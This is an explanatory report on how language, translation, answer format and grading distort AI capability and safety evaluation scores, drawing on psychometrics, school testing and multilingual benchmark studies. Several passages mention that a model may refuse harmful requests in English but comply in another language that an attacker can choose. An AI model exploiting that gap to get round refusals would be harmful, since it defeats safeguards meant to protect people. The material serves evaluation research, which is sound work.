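# When a capability evaluation measures language instead of the skill it names

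## What a capability score claims and how language gets into it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. A tester gives the system a set of questions or tasks, called items, then grades the answers and reports a score, usually the share of items the system got right. Most systems tested this way are large language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it and can then answer scientific questions, write software or operate other programs. Developers and governments take the score as a measure of a skill, such as finding flaws in software. But the score also depends on the language and format of the items, and on whether the grader recognises a right answer.

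Suppose a model can break into 80 of 100 practice computer systems when its instructions are in English. A tester then runs the same 100 tasks in Amharic, but the translator has rendered "buffer", a region of computer memory, as the word for a cushion. The model breaks into only 35, though its hacking skill hasn't changed. Now suppose a second model, which knows almost nothing about laboratory work, takes a multiple-choice biology test with four options per item. The right answers tend to be longer because the test writers took more care over them than over the wrong ones. The model picks the longest option every time and scores 70%. Someone who sees only the scores of 35% and 70% will conclude that the biology model is the more dangerous of the two.

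### What the scores are for

Mistakes like these matter most where a score triggers a decision. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes combining several such measurements into one profile, reviews earlier work, including WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, and tests by Phuong and colleagues of hacking and of a model's ability to spread by itself. The evaluation organisation METR gives models realistic tasks to carry out on their own, and developers publish their own findings in the "system cards" that accompany a new model.

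The decision usually depends on a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or restricts release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, quotes one developer that sets "alert thresholds" on its tests. A score above the threshold means the model may reach a more serious capability level before the next risk assessment. The same developer writes that it tries to equip the model with supporting software, so that the test captures what people will later build with it. The paper gives this half marks because the developer states an intention without showing that its efforts match those of a real attacker. Those who set such thresholds want to know what malicious users could do with the model, and a failure caused by a bad translation doesn't show that.

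An alignment evaluation measures how a model behaves or what it values, including whether it refuses harmful requests. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, gives a model acting as an agent both safe and harmful tools, puts it under pressure, and records which tools it uses. It treats the model itself as the possible source of harm, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations are usually designed around a human attacker.

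### Constructs, and two ways to miss them

Psychologists faced the underlying problem long before language models existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Some tests can be checked against an outside measure. For example, an employer uses a block-manipulation test only to predict job performance, so the scores can be compared with that performance. No outside measure is fully adequate for a trait such as anxiety, and the committee coined the term "construct validity" for the kind of evidence that such a test needs. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is the skill or property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports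 claims about the construct.

In their main example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X may measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. If X also correlates with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45), and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl also list questions that construct validity should answer, including how far a test is free of culture and whether a test of "interpretation of data" really measures reading ability.

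A language confound is an effect on a score that comes from language, wording, format or cultural familiarity and is not part of the construct. To check for one, a tester treats it as a rival explanation to the construct, as Cronbach and Meehl treated ambition, and looks for a measurement on which the two explanations predict different results.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, sorted the failures of tests into two groups that test designers still use. A test can cover too little of the construct ("construct underrepresentation"). Its scores can also depend on things unrelated to the construct ("construct-irrelevant variance"), which Messick divided into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge are the standard example of irrelevant difficulty, and the Amharic hacking test has the same fault. Irrelevant easiness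 arises when extraneous clues let people answer correctly without the skill, as the long options did in the biology test. Messick thought every assessment has some degree of both underrepresentation and irrelevant variance.

Evaluators who focus on language can easily overlook underrepresentation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, points out that strong performance on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning, tool use or execution. A hacking test made up of quiz questions gives little evidence of hacking ability, even if its English is flawless.

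Researchers have since applied the idea to AI. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and recommended that a benchmark measure the intended phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) observes that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics and don't care about any particular mathematics benchmark. Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks together will give a better estimate than one, because their separate errors average out.

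Averaging works for errors that are independent of each other, but language confounds often aren't. If twenty benchmarks all use English and demand the same answer format, those irrelevant demands push all twenty scores in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the error. Kearns ran into a similar problem with model size. Size drives performance on nearly everything, and the "capabilities" that earlier statistical methods extracted from pooled scores were largely a stand-in for it.

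### Four points of entry

Language can enter a score when the model reads the item, when the item assumes background knowledge, when the model produces its answer, and when someone or something grades it. A small formula helps to see how the effects add up. Let *s* be the probability that the model can solve the problem once it has understood it, and let *r*, *k*, *e* and *c* be the probabilities that it reads the item correctly, has the background knowledge, expresses its answer in the required form, and gets credit for a right answer. If these are independent of each other (a simplification), the model earns its mark honestly with probability

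*q* = *s* × *r* × *k* × *e* × *c*

and if *g* is the chance of getting credit in some other way, such as by guessing or following a clue, then

expected score = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *g*.

A model with a skill of 0.80 and no lucky credit scores 65% if each of the four steps works 95% of the time. It scores 42% if each step works 85% of the time, as might happen in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training). This 23-point difference is a cross-lingual gap, a difference between a model's scores on the same test in two languages, and here it arises with no difference in skill. The biology model has a skill close to zero and lucky credit of 0.70, so it scores 70%.

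Long sentences, rare words, ambiguous instructions and bad translations in a test item mostly lower a score. Bean and colleagues note that complex instructions hurt weaker models disproportionately, so such instructions can also exaggerate the gap between two models. Wording raises a score when it gives away the answer, or when the model saw the same sentences in training and recalls what followed them.

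**Cultural and local knowledge.** An item about dosage may assume that the reader knows a country's units or prescription rules, and even a perfect translation keeps that assumption. This usually lowers the score of a model that has read little about the country. Familiar material raises scores instead. Messick's examples are a reading test whose passage some readers already know well, and a sight-reading test built on a piece that some musicians have practised. General knowledge also affects reasoning tests, since a wrong answer may come from a missing fact. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the facts separately and adjusting the score.

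**Producing the answer.** About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review require a structured output such as JSON, a strict notation for data. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket gets no credit. Strict formats therefore lower scores, as does requiring an answer in a language that the model reads better than it writes. Multiple choice tends to raise scores because recognising an answer is easier than producing one and a guess is sometimes right.

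Language can raise or lower a score during grading, depending on the grader. Most benchmarks rely at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored string. A model therefore loses marks if it writes a decimal comma where the key has a point, or uses the local name of a chemical. Other testers use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, and it may give credit for fluent prose with little substance. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) shows how to check for this. The researchers made altered copies of 545 test responses, some with meaningless padding, some with different spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure, and some that were off topic. A scorer that responds only to substance should give the first two kinds their original marks and fail the off-topic copies.

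### What schools learned from testing pupils in a second language

School testing has the longest experience with language confounds. ETS's *Guidelines for the Assessment of English Language Learners* (2009), written for people who design tests for American schools, state that almost all assessments measure language proficiency to some degree. A pupil who can do the arithmetic in a word problem may fail because they don't understand the wording. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026), from the field's current handbook, treats the opportunity to show the skill a test is meant to measure as part of the test's fairness.

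A gap between groups does not prove that language is the cause, since pupils who speak another language at home may also have had less schooling in the subject. *Final Report of Language Background as a Variable in NAEP Mathematics Performance* (Abedi, Lord and Plummer, 1997) gives stronger evidence from the national mathematics tests that American eighth-graders took in 1990 and 1992. Pupils who mainly spoke another language at home scored lower, and the link between home language and score was stronger on longer and more linguistically complex questions. Weaker mathematics alone would not obviously produce that pattern, although longer questions may also contain harder mathematics.

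An experiment can rule that out by holding the mathematics fixed. *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010) compared original mathematics items with versions in simpler wording. The researchers assigned the two versions at random within each class (Education Week, 2010). Simpler wording helped English learners most, helped other pupils with weak English scores somewhat, and made virtually no difference to pupils who were proficient in English. This is what one would expect if the original wording had stopped some pupils from showing mathematics they could do. If the new items had simply tested easier mathematics, the proficient pupils should have gained too, unless they were already getting nearly everything right.

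Later evidence about the remedy is less encouraging. *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?* (Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez, 2020) pooled 26 studies with 11,069 English learners. Changes meant to reduce the language burden raised scores by an average of 0.16 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.28), but the effect varied greatly between studies. No single type of change, including simplified English, had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. So language does affect the scores of pupils with limited English, but rewording a test may remove little of that effect, and testers have to measure whether it does.

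Translating a test does not always solve the problem either. Research summarised by CRESST, an American centre for research on testing, found that pupils tend to do best on mathematics tests in the language in which they learned mathematics. Some Spanish-speaking pupils did worse on a Spanish version because their lessons had been in English. Similarly, if a language model's training data on chemistry was mostly in English, a test in another language may understate its ability in chemistry. The research CRESST summarises also found that clearer wording helped all pupils, including those without a language problem, which suggests that some items are just badly written.

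AI testers have an advantage over schools because they can start a model anew for every run. They can give it the same item in English and Spanish as often as the budget allows, whereas a pupil who has seen the item in English cannot come to it fresh in Spanish.

### Command of language and reasoning

All this assumes that skill with language and skill at the task can vary independently. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) give the best-known argument for this in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They call knowledge of a language's rules and patterns "formal linguistic competence", such as knowing to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". "Functional linguistic competence" is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding, none of which is specific to a particular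 language.

Mahowald and colleagues draw their evidence from people. Brain scans show that a network of areas responds when someone listens to, reads or produces sentences, but not when they work with arithmetic, logic or computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language after a stroke or a degenerative disease, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that it is unsafe to infer good thinking from good language, or bad language from bad thinking. A grader can make a version of the first mistake by crediting an answer because it reads well. A tester can make the reverse mistake, inferring poor ability from poor language, by concluding from clumsy answers in Amharic that the model cannot hack.

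Brains are weak evidence about software, and Mahowald and colleagues judged models of the GPT-4 generation, whose patchy reasoning is no guide to current systems. Their distinction between language and other abilities has held up better than their verdict on those models. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed an open model, OLMo 2, through its training. Within 25 billion tokens (pieces of text, roughly words), the model scored above 80% on a grammar test covering 67 linguistic phenomena. On questions that require tracking another person's false belief, it needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance, and on some of them it got worse with further training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that another model began producing well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching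 jump in mathematics or general knowledge. Fluent text is therefore poor evidence of a model's other abilities, at least in small models early in training.

### Deciding which language demands belong to the skill

Sometimes language is part of what a tester wants to measure. Messick called deciding what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious", and gave the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. That skill is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. ETS similarly distinguishes mathematical skill by itself from the ability to do mathematics in a classroom where everyone speaks English. In both examples, the two tests could use identical items and differ in the claim someone wants to make from the score.

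A tester can decide which language demands belong in a test by first writing down the claim, including who would use the model, for what, and in which language. The tester can then ask, for each language demand, whether a model that failed it would also fail at the activity in the claim. If so, the demand belongs to the construct. Otherwise, it is a confound, and the tester should remove it or measure it separately.

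Fluency in the audience's language is part of the skill of persuasion, because a clumsy message persuades fewer people, though a grader can still give fluency too much weight. Writing well is not part of the skill of exploiting a software flaw, because the attack's success depends on how the target program responds to the input it receives. That skill does include some reading, since real software comes with documentation and error messages, often in English, but it doesn't include coping with the phrasing of the tester's instructions.

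Advising a novice in a laboratory falls in between. A correct protocol is useless to a beginner who cannot follow it, and a good adviser notices from a confused question that something has gone wrong in the experiment. Explaining clearly in the novice's own language is therefore part of the skill, but elegance and a scholarly tone are not. Bean and colleagues advise measuring the components of a composite skill separately. Here that means giving one mark for whether the advice is correct and another for whether a beginner could act on it, because a single score would not show which part failed.

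ETS distinguishes two kinds of changes that a tester might make to repair a test. An "accommodation" changes the conditions but not the construct, while a "modification" also changes the construct, such as reading a text aloud to a pupil in a test of decoding print. Rewriting the instructions of a hacking task in plainer words is an accommodation, but polishing a model's messages before a panel rates their persuasiveness is a modification, and the result no longer describes the model.

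### The best language or a given language

Evaluators also have to decide which language counts for the claim. *Dancing with Deer* (2025), a paper on linguistic constructions, points out that a bilingual person applies the same reasoning in either language while following different grammatical rules, so functional skills are "to some extent" independent of language. If the same is true of a model, it may have a skill that it shows in only some of its languages. The most the model can do in any language and what it does in a given language are then separate quantities to report.

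A hospital in northern Nigeria that wants an assistant for Hausa-speaking patients needs to know the model's score in Hausa, however well it does in English. Someone who wants to rule out that a model could help with a cyberattack needs its highest score in any language, because an attacker can write in English or use a translation program. An average over languages is useful for neither purpose, and it falls whenever the tester adds a language that the model speaks badly.

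For refusals, by contrast, the lowest rate across languages is the one that matters, because an attacker can choose which language to use. A model that refuses harmful requests in English but complies in Zulu is only as safe as it is in Zulu. The difference between the two languages is a real defect of the model, and a tester who adjusted the scores to remove it would hide that defect.

The highest of many scores tends to overstate the skill. Every score contains some luck, and the best of twenty languages is likely to be one in which the model was lucky. Retesting the model in that language on fresh items removes most of the error.

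## How often evaluations mix language with the skill they name

Nobody has yet counted how often language confounds distort dangerous-capability or alignment evaluations. The closest evidence is the review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for AI in general. Many of the designs they describe could allow a language confound. But they read papers and did not rerun any tests, so they could not tell how many scores a confound had changed.

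### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A small language model then screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. In a check on 50 papers, it wrongly dropped one of the nine relevant ones. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the remaining papers and kept 445. One expert answered a long questionnaire about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

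| What the experts recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Paper defines its construct | 78.2% |
| Benchmark measures the parts of a composite construct separately | 261 of the 307 to which this applied |
| Designers drew at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Designers used only items that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Program checks at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
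| Paper reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first figure is less reliable than it looks. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed on whether a paper defined its construct only 54% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. They also agreed poorly on how designers had sampled their items. The questionnaire covered the sampling method but not whether the designers had justified it.

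None of the questions covered whether a benchmark separates its construct from the other skills the task requires. The closest item, on composite constructs, addresses a different issue. A benchmark of "agentic" ability might have separate scores for planning and tool use, even though both depend on reading the same complicated instructions.

The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its designers say the problems are difficult because they combine reading comprehension with logical reasoning, yet each model gets a single score. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem demands. A tester could then check whether scores fall as the reading gets harder, much as Abedi and colleagues did with American eighth-graders. GSM8K also requires arithmetic, which its designers recognised as a possible confound and handled by giving their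 own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer to let every model answer with a mathematical expression and have the scoring program calculate the result.

Their general advice is to test separately whether a model can use the required format, and to let it retry after a formatting mistake. They also want designers to validate any software that extracts answers from a model's text, add reworded items, and check whether the model's errors correlate with something other than the construct. For example, if most failures occur on the items with the longest instructions, the instructions may be causing them.

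### What correlations between benchmarks can show

Scores from many models provide some of the evidence that reading papers cannot. If two benchmarks measure the same construct, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Scores on the two benchmarks should also correlate more with each other than with scores on tests of different constructs, which is called discriminant validity. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlate no more with FrontierMath scores than with scores on a geography quiz, the results are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

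Kearns examined how 4,395 open models did on 19 groups of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from formal logic to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between pairs of groups was 0.64, and still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what a model's size would predict. So the models rank in similar orders on quite different puzzles, and size is only part of the reason.

The usual tool for such data is factor analysis, which assumes that

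*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* its hidden abilities, *L* the extent to which each score depends on each ability, and *e* the error peculiar to each score. Kearns made the abilities depend on the logarithm of the model's size, with room for models of the same size to differ. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one, since weak models bottom out at the level of guessing.

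In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared. In Kearns's version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to explain most of the change. The dominant factor may still have been a proxy for size, as Kearns concluded, and adding size did improve the balance between fit and complexity. Kearns's method also predicted scores on a held-out group of puzzles better than a rival method in 12 of 19 cases, though the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64).

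Like averaging, this method can't remove a language confound that all the tests share, because the error term absorbs only what is specific to one group of puzzles. Format could hardly affect these data, because every item was multiple choice and the software took the option the model gave the highest probability, so no model could lose marks for a badly formatted answer.

### Crossing skills with test methods

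In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a better design, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which a tester measures every skill with every method and compares the correlations. Suppose 30 models take a biology test and a hacking test, each in a multiple-choice and a written version. If the two biology tests correlate at 0.45 while the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.75, the format affects the rankings more than the subject does. The tester could make the same comparison using English and Swahili versions instead of the two formats.

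In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to apply this to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including WMDP and several refusal tests. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether a shared concept or a shared format (multiple choice, exact match or a judge model) better predicted how similarly two benchmarks rank models. Both predicted similarity, but format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, judge models and all other grading, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater similarity.

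However, these existing benchmarks were not designed to test each concept in each format. Most of the tests graded by a judge model were refusal tests, so it is hard to separate the effect of the judge from that of the subject matter. One multiple-choice refusal test is more informative, because its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the written refusal tests. The study did not measure differences between languages, since Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks with items outside English or the Latin alphabet.

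Desai and colleagues also obtained a rough count of format confounds. Eight of their benchmarks asked for free text, used exact matching, and had published results for three of the same models. On four of them, the three models ranked in a different order from the published one. The earlier testers had shown models worked examples, which conveyed the expected format, and Desai and colleagues had not. One large model produced no scorable answer to any item on a test of matching brackets. The instructions for another benchmark, bAbI, call for a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled items ask for a two-step route such as "west north". A model that follows the instructions gets those items wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. Eight benchmarks and three fairly old models are too few to generalise from, but the results show that format can change models' ranking as well as their scores.

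Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a crossed design in which rewording, translation and assigned personas are the methods. They treat an observed change in a model's answers as the sum of a real trait, an effect of the method and random error. To isolate the effect of language, they convert answers into points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and calculate

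language divergence = average distance between languages ÷ average scatter under rewording.

If rewording an English question scatters the answers by 0.5 units and the answers in different languages lie 1.5 units apart, dividing the second number by the first gives a ratio of 3. A ratio near 1 means translation changes the answers about as much as rewording does. The comparison makes sense because a tester who sees only the gap between languages can't tell how much of it would have appeared with any change of wording.

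Sakhawat and colleagues report no new measurements, though, and the ratio depends on the software that places the answers in the space. If that software handles Bengali badly, testers will attribute its errors to the model under test. A faulty translation would also raise the ratio. The proposal suits questions about values or opinions, but its designers rule it out for logic, arithmetic and computer code, where changing one character can reverse the meaning. That excludes much of what a hacking evaluation tests. For those skills, a tester can still test every combination of language and format and compare ordinary scores.

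### Which languages the tests cover

A crossed design needs tests in several languages, and few exist for the most dangerous skills. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes public tests of advanced cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as "especially concentrated in English", but gives no count. According to the brief, multilingual safety tests in general usually cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. One such test, LinguaSafe, has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, according to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which tests how moving items to another geopolitical setting affects results on national security and public safety.

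*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. A separate survey of nearly 300 safety publications, summarised in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), found that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention. The survey also found that researchers poorly document which languages they study, so any such count is approximate. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes English as also dominating benchmarks, methods for making models safe and studies of attacks.

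Counting languages also overstates how much independent testing there is. The existing multilingual safety benchmarks mainly translate English datasets, as *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) points out, so they lack harmful content specific to other cultures. The Frontier Model Forum adds that if an English test has leaked into a model's training data, translations of that test may be compromised too.

An English-only refusal test misses any language in which the model refuses less. An English-only capability test does little harm if the model scores highest in English, but that may not always be the case. The Frontier Model Forum says that some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so English-only tests may understate what a model can provide. The Forum does not measure how large this effect is.

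Practical obstacles explain part of the gap. Each new language requires native speakers who are also experts in, say, chemistry. Export-control law may restrict who can see the items, and every additional translator or translation service is another way dangerous details could leak.

### Why the academic figures do not carry over

Researchers have counted faults in individual tests, such as biology questions that a model can answer without reading them and items garbled in translation. Nobody appears to have counted the language confounds in a broad sample of dangerous-capability or alignment evaluations.

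The audits closest to this question look for other faults. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 79 of the safety benchmarks it reviewed (38%) explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard, and that 143 (68%) relied on single exchanges with the model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether a general tendency to decline harmful requests exists and whether it alone determines scores on one refusal test, HarmBench. Desai and colleagues found that rankings from different refusal tests often correlated weakly and sometimes negatively, which gives some reason to doubt that refusal is a single tendency.

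No count exists of how often evaluations mix language with the skill they name, and anyone who attempts one will have to guard against their own errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined audits that alter a test's items and measure the effect on scores. They argue that software details that don't appear in the published numbers can produce an audit's conclusion. When they audited their own work on two models and five safety benchmarks, none of the results met their standard for confirmatory evidence.

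The figures from Bean and colleagues don't show how often evaluations mix language with the skill they name. For example, a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require structured output, but a strict format doesn't lower the score of a model that has mastered it. Their sample is also limited, since only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment and the review leaves out tests that AI companies released without peer review. Developers increasingly keep their most sensitive tests private, so an outside reviewer could not draw a representative sample of those tests.

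Dangerous-capability evaluations also differ in form from typical academic benchmarks, which could raise or lower the rate. Developers often put effort into software and instructions that help a model perform at its best, which should remove some format failures. But a hacking task may take dozens of steps, each with its own required syntax. A model that gets the syntax right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. If the software doesn't let the model correct its mistakes, a format problem that would lower a quiz score by one point could lower the score on such a task by 40.

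## Checking the translation and the answer parsing before blaming the model

A model may score lower in French than in English because it is worse at French, because the French questions differ in meaning from the English ones, or because the program that extracts the answers misreads them. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a Google study, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined these explanations on MGSM, a standard multilingual test. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that professional translators put into ten other languages.

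All eleven models in the study scored between 94% and 99% in English. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French. That is odd because there is so much French text to train on, and GPT-5 scored 95.2% in Swahili, which has far less. French was also the worst language for both Gemini models and both Claude models. When models from three companies share such an odd weakness, the test is more likely to be the cause than the models.

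### How a parser turned 2,000 into 2

The first fault was in the parser, a program from the benchmark site Kaggle that extracts the final number from a model's answer. It looked for the word "Réponse", deleted any commas after it and took the last number, treating a full stop as a decimal point. But French writers use a comma for decimals and a full stop or a space to separate thousands, so the parser recorded "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and "12,00" (twelve) as 1200.

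The replacement parser takes the last number in the response, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and removes all remaining separators. GPT-5's French score rose from 80.0% to 90.0% on the same questions. Peter and colleagues attribute this to the number formats, though the new parser also stopped requiring the word "Réponse", which may explain some of the gain. The parser works only because every MGSM answer is a whole number. On a test with decimal answers, it would turn 12.5 into 125, and the researchers warn others to revise it before reusing it.

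In Bengali, models often answered in Bengali digits, which the old parser did not convert, so "১৮" did not match "18". Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 45.2% in Bengali at first, 86.4% with the new parser, and 91.2% after the researchers also corrected the questions. The smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 74.0% at first, 29 points above the 27B model, but was 5.6 points below it after both fixes.

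Parsing failures can lower English scores too. For *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, researchers could not get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer English questions in a form their program could read, and it scored 4.8% on the questions written in English. It also appeared to do 24 points better on other countries' questions in the original language than in English translation, while no other model's advantage exceeded 6.4 points. The researchers left Claude out of their analysis of how knowledge carries over between languages.

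### Questions that changed their meaning

The second fault was in the questions. In one English problem, a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". The German version gives the discount on each additional glass. Four glasses cost $16 in English (5 + 3 + 5 + 3) and $14 in German (5 + 3 + 3 + 3), so a model that solves the German problem correctly is marked wrong. Another English question is how many girls are not in the girl scouts, while the German question is how many are. In a third problem, an orange costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English and five times less in German.

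Some of the English originals were also faulty, and Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250. In one, Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, but the answer key is based on Lylah earning 30% less than Adrien, which gives a different salary. Another asks how long it takes to prepare some potatoes but doesn't specify minutes or seconds.

GPT-5's results with each combination of repairs were:

| Questions and parser | English | French | Gap |
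|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, original parser | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 |
| Original questions, new parser | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 |
| Corrected questions, original parser | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 |
| Corrected questions, new parser | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 |

With the new parser, correcting the questions raised the French score by another 8.4 points. The total French gain of 18.4 points is larger than the original gap, but the rewording also raised the English score by 2.0 points, so the remaining gap is 1.2 points, or three questions.

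Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.4% in Bengali before the repairs, 91.6% with either repair alone, and 98.8% with both. A tester who tried the repairs only one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

Some gaps remained after both repairs. GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English. That gap is much better evidence of a real weakness than the original French scores, because the repairs removed the most obvious faults in the test.

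### Finding bad items without rereading all of them

Rereading every item in every language is slow, so the researchers let the models' failures show them where to look:

1. Several models answer every translated question.
2. Where most of the strong models fail, Gemini 2.5 Pro translates the question again.
3. Gemini checks that the new translation keeps all the relevant facts.
4. The models try the new version.
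5. If they still fail, the researchers repeat the process, or reword the English if they think it is ambiguous.

This procedure misses errors that the models silently correct. One German item says "Thursday" where the English says "Tuesday", which makes the problem unsolvable as written. Most models inferred the intended day and answered correctly, so the procedure didn't flag the item, and the researchers found the error only by reading it. Such an error has little effect on a strong model's score, but a weaker model may not infer the intended meaning.

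Because the procedure examines only items that strong models fail, its repairs nearly always raise scores, and a mistranslation that makes a problem easier stays in the test. The procedure also needs models that can already solve most of the test. If the best model completes only a fifth of the tasks in a hacking evaluation, a failure is weak evidence of a mistranslation. In that case, a tester can limit the check to tasks that models complete in English but fail in translation, or use the item statistics described in a later section.

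### What a translation error costs on average

MGSM is one small test, and French was its most extreme case among the strongest models. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated the effect more generally. They used translations by the DeepL service of GSM8K, the science test ARC and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Language models marked the errors in each translation, and one of them also marked flaws in the English originals. The researchers then fitted

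probability of a right answer = σ(*aT* + *bS* + *cE* + *C*),

where *T* is 1 if the translation contains an error, *S* is 1 if the English original has a flaw, and *E* is 1 if the same model solves the item in English. *C* adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Across 4,993 answers from eight models, the chance of a right answer was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when the translation had an error, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among items that the model solved in English, the chance was 6 to 11 points lower. Flaws in the English were associated with a drop of just under 4 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in the translations used for 63% of the answers. Multiplying 63% by the 6.76-point drop estimated from its marking gives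 an overall loss of about 4.3 points. Removing the estimated effect hardly changed the ranking of the models.

These are correlations. Intricate wording may make a question harder both to translate and to answer in any second language, and success in English accounts for only part of that. The marking was also imperfect. Even GPT-5.2, which did best, agreed only moderately with professional translators on which words were wrong (an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 is perfect).

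A single translation error can make every model fail an item. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) ran twelve models on another multilingual descendant of GSM8K. In two of its problems, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots" in the English version, but the Bengali and Chinese versions leave out the spots. For one of these problems, the answer key gives the share of all puppies that are spotted as 89%, while the translated text supports 11%. All twelve models scored zero on both problems in both languages. A language model that classified the errors attributed 27 of 32 such failures to a particular reasoning fault, but native speakers found that fault in only four of them in one round of review and eight in the other.

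Beesetty also tried a very simple script that compares the numbers in each item across languages. It caught an error in a Chinese item. In the English version, five complexes have eight vacant apartments each, but in the Chinese, every apartment is vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. The script also wrongly flagged Bengali digits and Japanese fractions, and it missed the error in the puppies item because the translation kept all the numbers.

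### Machine translations can be easier than human ones

Translation errors usually make a test too hard, but a translation can also make a test easy enough to hide a gap in performance between languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models, all trained to choose among fixed options, on the same items in English, a human translation and a language model's translation. The models did better on the machine translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

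| Test | English | Machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

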